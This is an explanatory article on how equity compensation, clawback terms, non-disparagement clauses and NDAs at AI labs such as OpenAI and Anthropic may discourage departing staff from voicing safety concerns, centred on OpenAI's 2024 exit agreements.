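# Whistleblowing at AI labs: how financial incentives shape whether departing staff voice safety concerns

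## Shares, exit papers and whistleblowing: the background

Whistleblowing at AI labs is the reporting of danger or wrongdoing by current or former staff of the companies that build the most capable AI systems. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Google and Meta run labs inside much larger businesses. Much of the information an outsider would need to judge a system's safety, such as internal test results or the reasons for a model's release date, exists only inside the company, so employees are among the few people who can give early warning.

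The same employees often hold a large stake in their employer. In May 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had told departing staff they would lose shares they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. According to *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from the legal think tank LawAI, OpenAI apologised and promised to drop the term. How far such financial stakes keep safety concerns from becoming public depends a good deal on when staff earn their shares, when they can sell them, and what agreements they sign.

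### Salary and equity

A lab pays its staff partly in salary and partly in equity, meaning a stake in the company. The lab promises a new employee a certain number of shares or share-like units, which the employee earns over time by staying, a process called vesting. Employees who leave normally keep their vested equity, which they have already earned, and lose their unvested equity, which was promised for future service. Many grants also have a vesting cliff, a minimum period of service before any equity vests, so an employee who resigns even a week before the cliff gets none of the grant.

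Equity takes several forms. A stock option is a right to buy a share later at a price fixed now. A restricted stock unit (RSU) is a promise to give an employee a share once they have served long enough, without their paying for the share. For years OpenAI gave its staff a less common form, the profit participation unit (PPU). Sherwood News explained that investors in OpenAI under its old structure acquired a claim on the profits of its for-profit subsidiary instead of ordinary shares, and that staff received similar units. A PPU's value rose and fell with the value of the company.

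Accounts differ on whether OpenAI still uses PPUs. *A Thoughtful Approach to Liquidity at OpenAI* (2026), by the wealth manager Aspiriant, describes a reorganisation that turned PPUs into common stock and says newer grants are often RSUs. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026), published two months later, still lists PPUs among the things OpenAI offers. Aspiriant's account is probably more reliable because it describes a specific conversion, while Gitau and colleagues mention PPUs in passing. The difference matters little to whether departing staff stay silent.

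Gitau and colleagues, writing for the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports insiders at AI companies, put the median total pay of Anthropic engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57% of it coming from equity. That would mean roughly $245,000 to $317,000 a year in stock. The figures are based on pay that employees chose to disclose, and nobody has checked them against payroll.

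Anthropic's own accounts suggest a higher figure. Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, calculated from the company's prospectus that compensation cost about $107,000 per employee per month in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $1.3 million a year. This is not directly comparable with AIWI's figure, which is the median for engineers in a voluntary sample. Kabir's is a mean across the whole payroll, so a few very large grants can raise it, and it measures the company's cost, which may differ from what staff could spend.

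A third figure, the average value of an employee's equity, received more attention than either. When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, Fore (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth…*, reported that the company's 5,300 employees held about $232 billion, or an average of $44 million each. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) explains the calculation and why the result doesn't describe any particular employee. The calculation adds about 1.77 billion shares under option to 1.03 billion RSUs, multiplies by the offer price of $83, and divides by headcount. It leaves out taxes and the roughly $5.2 billion that staff would have to pay to exercise their options. It also divides the pool equally, although employees' holdings vary widely. Fore cites an estimate that at least 400 early hires would be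 worth $100 million or more.

The RSUs in that pool matter most here because staff who left before they vested would ordinarily forfeit them. None had met their service condition on 19 November 2026, and at the offer price they were worth about $85 billion.

### Turning shares into money

Vested shares in a private company are hard to sell. No stock exchange lists them, and the company usually restricts who may buy them. The main way to sell them is through a tender offer, an event the company runs at which holders may sell at a set price.

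In an early OpenAI tender offer, investors bought profit units from staff, as Victor and Woo reported in *OpenAI Wraps Up Tender as AI Talent War Heats Up*. In late 2024 the Japanese investor SoftBank offered $210 a share for up to $1.6 billion of stock. Fortune (2024) reported that about 400 current and former employees stood to benefit, and that sellers had to have received their units more than two years earlier. In August 2026 OpenAI itself bought back about $7 billion of stock from current and former staff, according to 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. That report calls company-run tenders the main way for staff to get cash before a listing, though some sell in separate private deals.

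The company has a say in when a tender offer happens and who may take part. A former employee it leaves out still owns the shares but may have to wait years to sell them. This gives the company some leverage over people who have left, even if it never takes back any shares.

Staff may also choose to keep their shares. OpenAI's valuation rose from $157 billion at the time of the SoftBank deal to $852 billion in August 2026, so those who held on to their shares gained a great deal. At Anthropic, staff sold less in an early 2026 tender than investors had reportedly been willing to buy, perhaps because some expected a better price after a listing.

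A stock-market listing, or initial public offering (IPO), changes this situation by creating a public market for a company's shares. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the share sale, states that its main class of stock had no public market before the offering. Anthropic (2026) set the price on 18 November, with trading to start the next day. OpenAI is still private. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a technology newsletter, wrote in October that observers expected it to list in 2027.

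Insiders usually cannot sell all their shares right after a listing because of a lock-up, an agreement not to sell for a set period. Fore reports that non-founder employees of Anthropic could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day and another 35% after the company announces its 2026 results. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) lists further release dates from 15 December into February, with more batches over the following year. Former employees could also sell on the first day. The stock opened at $111.50 and closed its second day at $88.30, a fall of about a fifth before insiders could sell most of their shares. Once the lock-up ends, a former employee can generally sell through any broker without asking the old employer.

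### One employee, from offer letter to exit

In an invented example, Ingrid, an engineer, joins a private lab in March 2023 on a salary of $280,000. She also receives a grant of 19,200 units, then worth $50 each, which vest over four years with a one-year cliff. At that price, her equity is worth $240,000 a year, or 46% of her total pay, which is within the range AIWI gives for Anthropic. She leaves after thirty months.

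| Date | What happens to her equity | What she signs |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023: joins | 19,200 units promised, none vested | Offer letter, equity agreement, non-disclosure agreement |
| March 2024: reaches the cliff | 4,800 units vest at once, then 400 a month | Nothing |
| May 2025: tender offer at $150 | Sells 2,000 units for $300,000 before tax | Sale agreement |
| September 2025: leaves, with units at $200 | Keeps 10,000 vested units, loses 7,200 unvested | Possibly a general release, with or without a non-disparagement promise |

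Ingrid leaves with $2 million on paper, about seven years' salary, and gives up another $1.44 million that she would have earned by staying. Gitau and colleagues write that an employee at a real lab can also have several times a year's salary tied up in stock.

The last row of the table matters most. Ingrid signed her non-disclosure agreement when she joined, and it binds her whatever she does when she leaves. A general release is a new contract, and she has no obvious reason to sign it unless the lab offers something in return, usually severance pay. But some equity agreements contain a clawback, here meaning any term that lets the company cancel or take back vested equity. A lab with such a term can offer to let Ingrid keep her own $2 million if she signs. She can refuse in principle, but LawAI observes that few people seriously consider refusing when they fill in hiring papers, or when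 an employer threatens to withhold equity they have already vested.

### What each paper forbids

People often use "NDA" to refer to three different promises that can keep former staff quiet. A person can break any one of them while keeping the other two. Suppose Ingrid left because she thought the lab had rushed its tests of whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon.

A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) is a promise to keep specified information secret. An employee who signed one covering test results would breach it by telling a reporter, "The testers had six days, and the model failed two of their nine checks." She would also breach it by revealing that an unreleased model had passed every check, because the NDA covers favorable information as well as critical information.

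A non-disparagement agreement is a promise not to criticise the company, even on the basis of public facts. A former employee who had signed one would breach it by posting, "Anyone who reads the lab's published safety report can see that the testing was careless."

A general release is a contract in which a departing employee gives up legal claims against the employer, though the law does not let people sign away some claims. It restricts lawsuits more than speech. An employee would breach it, for example, by suing the lab for damages for pushing her out after she complained about its tests. The release also matters to whistleblowing because it is a long document that employees receive when they leave, and a company can write other promises into it, including a non-disparagement promise.

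An NDA limits the evidence a former employee can give for a safety warning, and a non-disparagement agreement bars them from criticising the company. Someone bound only by the NDA can still say publicly that the company is reckless, but without the details that would persuade a sceptic. Someone bound by both can say very little. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce an NDA against a genuine whistleblower, but LawAI notes that the agreement can still deter people from speaking.

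### Whistleblowing and its four audiences

LawAI describes the standard example of whistleblowing as an employee who sees their employer breaking the law and reports it to the authorities. But the whistleblower may also be a contractor, the danger may be legal, and the report may go to someone outside government. It helps to distinguish four audiences, because the risks to the speaker and the chance of a result differ with each.

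Most employees tell their managers first. Managers have the test results and can fix the problem quickly, but they may have caused it. Regulators and other public bodies, such as prosecutors and legislative committees, can demand documents and impose penalties within their legal powers, usually in confidence. Journalists have no such powers, but they can check a story against other sources and keep the source's name out of print. Telling the public directly, in a resignation post or an open letter, requires nobody's permission and reaches a wide audience at once. It also ties the speaker's name to the criticism, which makes a breach of a non-disparagement promise easy to prove.

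A protected disclosure is a report for which the law forbids an employer to punish the person who made it. Such punishment, whether dismissal, a lawsuit or loss of pay, is called retaliation. American statutes mostly protect reports to managers and to government rather than to the public. Gitau and colleagues would like the law to protect going public as a last resort, but they acknowledge that a general right to go straight to the public would be unprecedented in the United States.

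Safety warnings also differ from the standard example of whistleblowing because often nobody has broken a law. LawAI gives the example of a lab that releases a model even though its tests show that the model, with a little manipulation, gives extremely effective help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. Unless a statute or regulation forbids the release, California's general whistleblower law would not apply to an employee who alerts the government, because it covers reports of violations. The gap has narrowed since states began to write rules for AI developers. Gitau and colleagues point out that a lab's conduct may now breach California's safety-framework requirements, which would give an employee a violation to report. But many warnings are judgements about things no rule mentions, such as a test that was too easy or a risk the speaker expects from next year's model, and a company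 can call such warnings disparagement.

### Exit and voice

The usual terms for the choice such an employee faces come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who think an organisation is getting worse can leave, as a customer switches brands or a worker resigns, which Hirschman called exit. Or they can complain and try to change it, which he called voice. When people leave, managers learn that something is wrong but seldom what it is. They learn more from complaints, but complaining takes more effort and is riskier. Hirschman worried that easy exit can leave an organisation with little voice, because the members who care most about quality may be the first to go.

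Exit and voice can also go together. Ingrid could stay and argue, leave quietly, or leave and explain why. Hirschman remarked on how rarely American officials took the last course and resigned in open protest. Ingrid's unvested units give her a reason to stay, since she loses them by resigning whether or not she speaks out. A clawback tied to a non-disparagement promise gives her a financial reason to keep quiet after she leaves, when she no longer has a job to lose.

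## The argument that money keeps departing staff silent

*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of advanced AI models, put the argument briefly: employees who fear losing their equity do not tell the government about dangerous activities. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, made the case at more length. Their main example is Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher who put nearly $2 million of vested equity at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. Written out in steps, the argument runs:

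1. Some departing staff have serious safety concerns that the public does not know about.
2. Many of them hold equity that the company can cancel, or stop them from selling, after they leave.
3. They believe that voicing their concerns would put this money at risk.
4. Some of them would speak if the money were safe.

Therefore the way labs pay their staff keeps some safety concerns from becoming public.

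Contracts and company rules can settle premise 2. Premise 4 is the hardest to test because it is about what people who stayed silent would have done under different terms. Kokotajlo's case does not establish it, since the threat did not silence him.

### The decision as a sum

A simple model shows whom a financial threat could affect. A departing employee speaks if

V > p × E + L + C + S

V is the value she places on speaking, measured as the most she would give up to do it. E is the value of her equity, and p is how much speaking raises her chance of losing it. L, C and S are the legal, career and social costs of speaking. Few people make this calculation explicitly, and many would object to putting a price on conscience.

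Ingrid, the invented engineer, left her lab with $2 million of vested equity. This example assumes that the legal, career and social costs of speaking would come to $250,000 for her. The figures below are illustrative, and nobody knows the real chances. To allow for caution, the last column assumes that Ingrid has another $500,000 in savings and logarithmic utility, which means that halving her wealth would hurt her as much as doubling it would please her.

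| Chance of losing the equity | Average loss of equity | Total cost of speaking | Total cost if she is cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $100,000 | $350,000 | $443,000 |
| 20% | $400,000 | $650,000 | $938,000 |
| 80% | $1,600,000 | $1,850,000 | $2,060,000 |

If Ingrid would give up as much as $500,000 to warn the public, she speaks at a 5% chance of loss and stays silent at 20% or 80%. Without the threat, she would speak because she would face only the other $250,000 in costs. A colleague who would give up only $100,000 stays silent with or without the threat, and one who would give up $3 million speaks either way. At a 20% chance, ignoring caution, the threat changes the behaviour only of people who would give up between $250,000 and $650,000 to speak. Premise 4 amounts to the claim that a fair number of departing staff fall in a range like this.

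Timing makes the threat more effective than the table suggests. The lab asks Ingrid to sign as she leaves, when she may have nothing to warn about. Suppose she thinks there is a one in ten chance that she will ever want to give a warning, and that giving it would be worth $500,000 to her. Staying free to give it is then worth at most $50,000, much less than the $400,000 she would expect to lose from a 20% chance of losing $2 million, so she signs. If she learns something alarming a year later, she will already have promised not to criticise the lab.

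### Threats that nobody carries out

After OpenAI's contracts became public in May 2024, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had "never clawed back anyone's vested equity" (quoted in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*). OpenAI also told former staff in a message that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024).

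The threat could have worked even if nobody ever lost a unit, because p in the model is how likely an employee thinks she is to lose her units when she decides whether to speak. If the threat silenced everyone, the company would never need to carry it out.

The closest evidence comes from noncompete clauses, in which employees promise not to join a rival after they leave. Some American states refuse to enforce them. In *The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts* (2020), Starr, Prescott and Bishara used survey data on 11,500 people and found that workers with noncompetes changed jobs less often and were less likely to join competitors, even in states that don't enforce the clauses. This is a correlation, and firms that use noncompetes may differ in other ways that keep staff in place.

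A likely reason is that employees tend to believe even clearly unenforceable noncompetes bind them, as Prescott and Starr (2024) found in *Subjective Beliefs about Contract Enforceability*. Telling workers what the law was changed their beliefs, but the noncompete still seemed to affect their decisions about new jobs.

*Clause and Effect* (Cowgill, Freiberg and Starr, 2026) avoids the problem of comparing different kinds of firm by using an experiment. Two finance firms made about 14,000 job offers to freelance recruiters and randomly included or left out a noncompete. Leaving it out raised movement between the competing employers by 36 to 52%. An earlier version of the paper reported that many workers seemed unaware of the clause until the firm contacted them after the job ended. All these studies are about changing jobs, not criticising an employer. They make it plausible that an unused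 clause can deter people, but also suggest that many people do not notice what they have signed.

Beth Barnes appears to have been one of them. She worked at OpenAI and later became head of research at METR, a group that tests AI models. In a comment under *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post on the LessWrong forum, she wrote that she had signed the agreement but assumed it did not cover reasonable or factual criticism. She was fairly sure it had never occurred to her that OpenAI could take back her equity, and she did not recall fear of a financial penalty affecting any decision, so her p in the model was close to zero.

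Barnes and Jacob Hilton, another former employee who had signed the agreement, both thought OpenAI would have damaged itself by enforcing it against a reasonable critic. Hilton added that the agreement's main effect therefore depended on how constrained each person felt, which outsiders cannot easily see. Both were willing to discuss the matter in public, and anyone who felt more constrained would have been less likely to do so.

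Google DeepMind faced a similar dispute in late 2026 over contract clauses that restrict criticism for life. According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), Google says it does not apply the restriction to former employees and has changed the contracts of new hires, but researchers want it to amend the old contracts too. They have a point, because an employer that never intends to use a clause loses little by deleting it, and while the clause remains, staff have to trust that future managers will not use it either.

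### Five financial pressures

People who say that money keeps departing staff silent may mean any of five financial pressures. Each involves a different sum and would affect who speaks out, and when, in a different way.

Clawback of vested equity usually puts the most money at risk. If the threat of it keeps people silent, departing staff with large unsold holdings should speak out less than similar colleagues who left before their vesting cliff or had already sold. Criticism should also rise once staff believe the company has given up the power to claw equity back.

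A company that has promised never to cancel anyone's shares can still exclude former staff from tender offers. Sayidali and colleagues call the leverage that labs gain from running these sales enormous. Barnes wrote that she would have sold her OpenAI equity sooner if she could, but chances to sell came only occasionally, and OpenAI did not let her donate it in the meantime. Suppose Ingrid has $2 million of shares she cannot sell for years and would accept $1.4 million for them today. Shutting her out of the sales then costs her $600,000. If this pressure is strong, we should expect leavers to stay quiet until they have sold, and former staff of listed companies to speak more freely than former staff of private ones. Once the lock-up ends, researchers will be able to compare Anthropic's former staff with OpenAI's.

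**Severance paid for silence** is money the employee does not already have, and she keeps her shares if she refuses it. If Ingrid already had a warning she would give up $500,000 to make, an offer of three months' salary, or $70,000, would not stop her. Severance should therefore silence mainly people whose concerns are mild or who have none yet, since those with grave concerns would turn it down. An employee who accepts it and later speaks out risks a lawsuit, even if she has sold her shares.

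Staff lose their unvested equity when they leave, so worried staff have a reason to postpone resigning until the next vesting date and to avoid being fired before then. After they leave, that equity gives them no reason to keep quiet. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that Jacob Coxon gave up his equity to leave Anthropic. In the same interview, Coxon warned that companies under pressure to race have to cut corners.

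**Shares kept after leaving** create a pressure without any contract or threat, because a warning might lower their value. Suppose Ingrid sees a one in ten chance that her warning leads a regulator to delay the lab's next model, and expects a delay to cut the lab's value by 15%. Her expected loss is

0.10 × 0.15 × $2,000,000 = $30,000

This pressure is small compared with a 20% chance of clawback, which would cost Ingrid $400,000 on average, and by itself it would rarely silence someone like her. But for an early employee with $100 million in shares, the same calculation puts this pressure at $1.5 million. It should be strongest among founders and early hires, who may also know most about how the lab makes decisions. It would tend to make them more willing to discuss the dangers of AI in general, or rival labs, than their own lab, and they would tend to speak more freely after selling their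 shares.

A departing employee who has sold all her own shares may still hesitate to give a warning that would reduce the value of her friends' shares. Anthropic's staff hold $232 billion in equity, so a warning that took 1% off its value would cost them about $2.3 billion in total. In the model, colleagues' potential losses raise the social cost of speaking. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) similarly says that employees' self-censorship with outside reviewers becomes a greater concern if a rise in the company's market value acts as a collective reward.

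### What outsiders can infer from silence

People outside a lab may assume that former staff who stay silent left satisfied. Kelsey Piper, the Vox journalist who revealed OpenAI's exit agreement, reported that even acknowledging the agreement existed would breach it. Until her report, outsiders had no reason to suspect that a contract might explain the silence.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how far a secret agreement could mislead outsiders. Suppose 30% of leavers have a serious concern, and 60% of those would voice it if they were free to. If a leaver says nothing, an outsider should lower the chance that she has a serious concern from 30% to about 15%. Now suppose a secret agreement means that only 5% of those with a concern speak. Her silence should then lower the chance only to about 29%. An outsider who doesn't know about the agreement will still estimate 15%, about half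 the correct figure.

*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* proposed a partial remedy. It listed former OpenAI staff, estimated that more than 500 people might have signed the agreements, and found only five who had publicly reported being released. It invited former employees who were not bound by one to say so in a comment or by email, and offered to record their answers in a public spreadsheet.

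The name comes from the warrant canary, a sentence on a company's website stating that it has never received a secret government order to hand over customer data. If an order arrives, the company deletes the sentence, and readers can infer why. The OpenAI version doesn't need a statement made in advance, because Alice's silence becomes more conspicuous if Bob and Joe say they are free to criticise the company. One commenter pointed out that a company could draft future agreements to defeat the method, since a private contract might be able to force people to say false things, which the American government has little power to do.

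A more immediate problem was that people who had been released often said nothing about it. One of them explained in the comments that the release covered the promise not to criticise OpenAI but not the promise to keep the agreement secret, and that they had asked the company's permission before mentioning either. Piper wrote that the overwhelming majority of those released made no immediate public comment. She had stayed in touch with about half a dozen earlier interviewees, who all told her that OpenAI had released them. If one in ten released people announce it and nobody who is still bound does, an outsider who starts with a 50% estimate that someone is still bound should raise it only to 53% when that person stays silent.

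The proposal makes more sense for people whose work depends on public trust. The list included senior figures at government AI safety institutes and at organisations that evaluate AI models. Hilton objected that most of these jobs did not involve criticising companies, and that the people in them already had reason to avoid seeming partisan. Another commenter replied that outsiders would be unwise to believe someone who swore that an agreement had never influenced her work, even if she was telling the truth. The reply seems right, because a person who is free to make a short public statement loses very little by making it, and outsiders have few other ways to settle the doubt.

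### Other reasons for silence

Many departing staff may have no serious concerns. People change jobs for better pay or more interesting work, and Hilton thought most were not inclined to disparage a former employer anyway.

Confidentiality is another explanation, and Barnes listed it among the biggest forces against safety-related criticism of labs. She noted that NDAs already cover confidential information, so a non-disparagement promise further restricts only criticism based on public information. Some of this secrecy is legitimate. LawAI points out that publishing details of a model's dangerous capabilities could help others reproduce them, so a careful employee might say nothing for safety's sake. But a company can also use confidentiality as a pretext. Three workers dismissed by OpenAI say it punished them for being outspoken about safety, while the company says they mishandled sensitive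 information (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*).

Loyalty and career concerns are harder to separate. Barnes said labs have informal power over former staff because they can be less enthusiastic about joint research or make life harder for friends who still work there. She also mentioned wanting to be a neutral expert rather than a campaigner. A specialist interviewed for *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's audit office, said that being blacklisted across a whole field does more harm than retaliation at work. Foreign staff may also risk losing the right to stay in the country because, as Gitau and colleagues note, many hold visas that depend on an employer's sponsorship.

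Mousicos (2026) reported in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* that 82% of AI workers surveyed by Movchan Agency had kept quiet about a safety, capability or accuracy concern in an internal meeting. Asked why, 42% cited fear of blacklisting and 40% cited fear of losing equity or vesting. The survey is weak evidence about departing staff because it comes from a commercial agency and covers people still in their jobs, who can lose unvested equity by being fired.

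Finally, people may stay silent because they think speaking up would achieve nothing. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, studied 30 well-known whistleblowers from 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. Doubt that anyone would act on the report was a deterrent in 40 to 83% of cases, about as common as fear of retaliation (43 to 83%) or social costs (47 to 77%). The ranges are wide because the record was often unclear. Everyone in the sample spoke up, so the study cannot show which deterrent silences people. It also did not count loss of pay or shares separately from other retaliation.

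### Telling the explanations apart

Several of these reasons can affect the same person, but each would produce its own pattern across many departures.

| Reason for silence | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Money | Leavers with large unsold holdings speak less than similar leavers without them, and more of them speak after a sale or release |
| No serious concern | Leavers raise as few concerns in confidential interviews as they do in public |
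| Confidentiality | Leavers criticise the lab using public facts but hold back inside details |
| Loyalty | Leavers complain to managers and old colleagues but not to outsiders, whatever they own |
| Career | Leavers who have retired or changed fields speak more than those who want another AI job |
| Belief that speaking is useless | More leavers speak after someone else's warning gets a result |

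One commenter worked at OpenAI in 2017, when it was purely a non-profit and gave staff no equity. That person's exit agreement included a non-disparagement promise but no threat to shares. Comparing such people with those who left later could separate the clawback's effect from the promise's, but OpenAI in 2017 had no product like ChatGPT, and its staff had less to warn about. People who left shortly before and shortly after their vesting cliff would make a fairer comparison, though there are probably few of them.

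OpenAI's decision in May 2024 to release most former staff from their non-disparagement agreements gives a larger test. If the clawback had been keeping them silent, more of them should have spoken afterwards. But heavy press coverage at the same time may also have made speaking seem safer and more useful. Separating the two effects would require knowing who still held equity. The publicity reached all former staff, so if criticism rose only among those with unsold shares, that would suggest money had kept them silent.

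## What the exit contracts said: OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta

OpenAI had the power to cancel former employees' equity and to stop them from selling it, under documents that former employees gave to Kelsey Piper and that Vox published in May 2024. Outsiders know less about Anthropic's old terms, which only the company and people who signed them have described. Meta has taken a former employee to arbitration for breaking a promise not to criticise it.

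### OpenAI's exit papers

Piper (2024) first reported OpenAI's exit agreement on 17 May 2024, in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's team on controlling future AI systems, had resigned a few days earlier. Leike's first public message was only "I resigned", and former colleagues offered no explanation. The agreement, which Piper had seen, might explain the silence. It barred signatories from ever criticising OpenAI, and even from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Leavers who refused to sign, or who broke the agreement after signing, could lose all their vested equity.

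Vox ran a second report by Piper five days later, along with the documents themselves. The three most important were these.

| Document | Main effect | Signatory |
|---|---|---|
| Company agreement of Aestas, which held staff units (April 2023) | Cancels a leaver's units unless she signs a release within 60 days | Sam Altman, chief executive |
| Exit letter (2024) | Tells the leaver about the 60-day condition | Diane Yoon, vice-president of people, and Jason Kwon, general counsel |
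| General release (2024) | Lifelong non-disparagement and secrecy, in return for keeping vested units | Brad Lightcap, chief operating officer |

Under the Aestas (2023) agreement, units vested on the same schedule as those of Ingrid, the invented engineer. Anyone who left had 60 days to sign a general release of claims, or all their units, including vested ones, would "be cancelled and reduced to zero". The cancellation applied from the day they left, so they would also have to return any payments the units had earned since then. The release had to be in a form acceptable to the company, which in practice let OpenAI write it.

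Signing did not fully protect a former employee's units. OpenAI could buy them out at fair market value at any time. It also set the price and timing of each tender offer and decided who could take part. It could cancel all the units of a member it removed on certain grounds, including a good-faith judgement that keeping her would be "materially adverse" to the company's interests. Vox described this power as covering any employee the company dismissed, which is broader than the wording. Still, "materially adverse" is vague enough that a company could try to use it against a damaging critic.

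Altman's signature appears three times on the agreement. He signed for the company's manager and, under a power of attorney, for the members, so staff did not have to sign this document themselves.

OpenAI (2024) told departing staff in its exit letter that they had to sign a release within 60 days to keep their vested units. Signing gave them only the right to keep units they had already earned. In return, they gave up every legal claim against OpenAI that the law allows people to waive, and the release listed whistleblowing and retaliation claims among its examples.

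She also promised not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" about OpenAI to anyone in a manner "reasonably calculated" to harm its reputation. The promise had no end date and no exception for true statements. A separate paragraph required her to keep the terms secret "now and forever" from everyone except her lawyer, tax adviser, accountant and immediate family. She was liable if any of them disclosed the terms. For a proven breach, OpenAI could take back her equity and claim damages and legal fees. Most disputes would go to a private arbitrator instead of a court.

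The release did let a departing employee give information to any state or federal agency and take part in its investigations, so it did not forbid the reports to government that *Certified Safe* discusses. It restricted what she could tell journalists and the public. A worried employee could easily have missed the difference, especially since she also had to notify OpenAI promptly of any court or agency order that required her to speak.

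### Seven days to sign

The exit letter allowed 60 days, but the release became void unless the departing employee signed it within seven. In two cases that Vox reviewed, former employees had a week to find a lawyer and decide whether to risk what could be millions of dollars. One asked for another week and got an email repeating the deadline. Another asked for two more weeks, and an OpenAI representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity" and that the company was "just doing things by the book".

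Vox reported that most departing employees signed. When one refused and hired a lawyer, OpenAI sent him new papers with a different threat. If he did not sign, he would keep his units but could not take part in future tender offers or any other sale that OpenAI arranged as a private company. Piper pointed out that the equity still depended on signing, but OpenAI could truthfully say it had never clawed any back.

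The second threat was smaller than the first, but still large. We assumed earlier that being shut out of sales for years would cost Ingrid $600,000, which is about a third of the $2 million she would lose if OpenAI cancelled her units.

Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

### What Altman and Kwon said they knew

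OpenAI first told Piper that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Sources close to the company told her that they understood this to be a change of policy. When she asked OpenAI whether it was, a spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

Altman apologised on 18 May. He acknowledged that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity and wrote that he "did not know this was happening". Kwon, by then chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. He took the blame for how long it had lasted.

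The signatures make both accounts harder to accept, especially Kwon's. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* took them to suggest that Altman did know about the clauses. That is possible, but the Aestas agreement is more than 50 pages of dense legal text, and chief executives often sign such documents without reading every clause. Altman's denial was about the exit papers, which other people signed. The letter Kwon signed as general counsel was short and stated the condition in one plain sentence. He may have signed such letters routinely, but a company's chief lawyer is the person most responsible for noticing a term like this. Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses had got into an agreement Altman signed without his knowing about them, and the company did not answer directly.

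Some former staff thought Altman had lied. In April 2025, twelve of them filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. One, Todor Markov, declared that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew of the company's practices and how involved he was in them, Fortune (2025) reported. Markov had by then moved to Anthropic, a competitor.

### Would the release have held up?

Nobody has tested OpenAI's release in court or, as far as is publicly known, in arbitration. Beth Barnes, the METR researcher who had signed it, wrote in a comment on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* that, according to legal advice she later received, the whole agreement was unlikely to be enforceable. She didn't give reasons, but the documents suggest several.

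A contract normally requires each side to give something. OpenAI only let departing staff keep units they already had, and in law a promise to let people keep their own property usually does not count as giving something. OpenAI could have answered that staff never fully owned the units, because the agreements that granted them made keeping them conditional on signing a release. On that view, OpenAI was giving up a real right to cancel the units.

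That answer works better for the release of claims than for the promise of silence. The Aestas clause required a leaver to release claims about matters "up to and including" her departure. It did not mention criticism, and a promise never to disparage the company applies to what she says after she leaves. An employee could reasonably have said that she had agreed to give up lawsuits to keep her units, but not to keep quiet for life.

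Leavers could also challenge the contract by arguing that they were pressured to sign. Courts are less willing to enforce terms that one side imposed by surprise and with little time to take advice. OpenAI had prepared for this too by having leavers declare in the release that they were signing voluntarily and without duress, and that they had either used a lawyer or chosen not to. If an arbitrator struck out one paragraph, the others would remain in force.

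Readers also disagreed about what the release forbade. It barred leavers from interfering with OpenAI's relationships with staff, suppliers and investors. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* at first took this to cover any action that might damage the company's finances. Jacob Hilton, another former employee, thought it was only meant to stop people from taking away OpenAI's business contacts, and the post was updated with a note that he might be right. His reading seems more natural, but a leaver with millions of dollars at stake would want to be sure.

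The non-disparagement promise was probably weak in law, at least against someone who made an honest and factual criticism. But a former employee could have tested this only by speaking out and then defending herself in private arbitration, paying half its costs, plus OpenAI's legal fees if she lost. The research on noncompete clauses suggests that many people would have treated the promise as binding anyway.

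### What OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI sent a memo to former employees on 23 May 2024. According to CNBC (2024), the company promised not to cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed an exit agreement. It also promised not to enforce other non-disparagement terms or non-solicitation terms, which bar leavers from recruiting former colleagues or taking business contacts. The company said it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers.

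OpenAI has said that it never took away vested equity, even from people who refused to sign, and no public case contradicts this. If the statement is true, Daniel Kokotajlo kept his units, although Piper initially reported that he had surrendered them.

OpenAI's release from non-disparagement had an exception for mutual agreements, in which the company also promises not to criticise the employee. Departing executives often negotiate such terms. Piper believed that Sutskever had one and that Anthropic's leaders, several of whom came from OpenAI, probably did too. The exception is fair because OpenAI could not cancel a mutual agreement without the other person's consent, but it may have left some of the best-informed people still bound by non-disparagement terms.

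OpenAI's wording also varied between former staff. It told one, who had worked there in 2017, that it was "releasing" them from any non-disparagement provision, and another that it "does not intend to enforce" the agreement. The second is weaker because intentions can change. Barnes raised another doubt, because the original release required both sides to sign any amendment and she had received only an email. OpenAI would still have found it very hard to sue someone who relied on its written assurance that it would not. The doubt matters more for the secrecy clause, because under the release, waiving one provision did not automatically waive the others.

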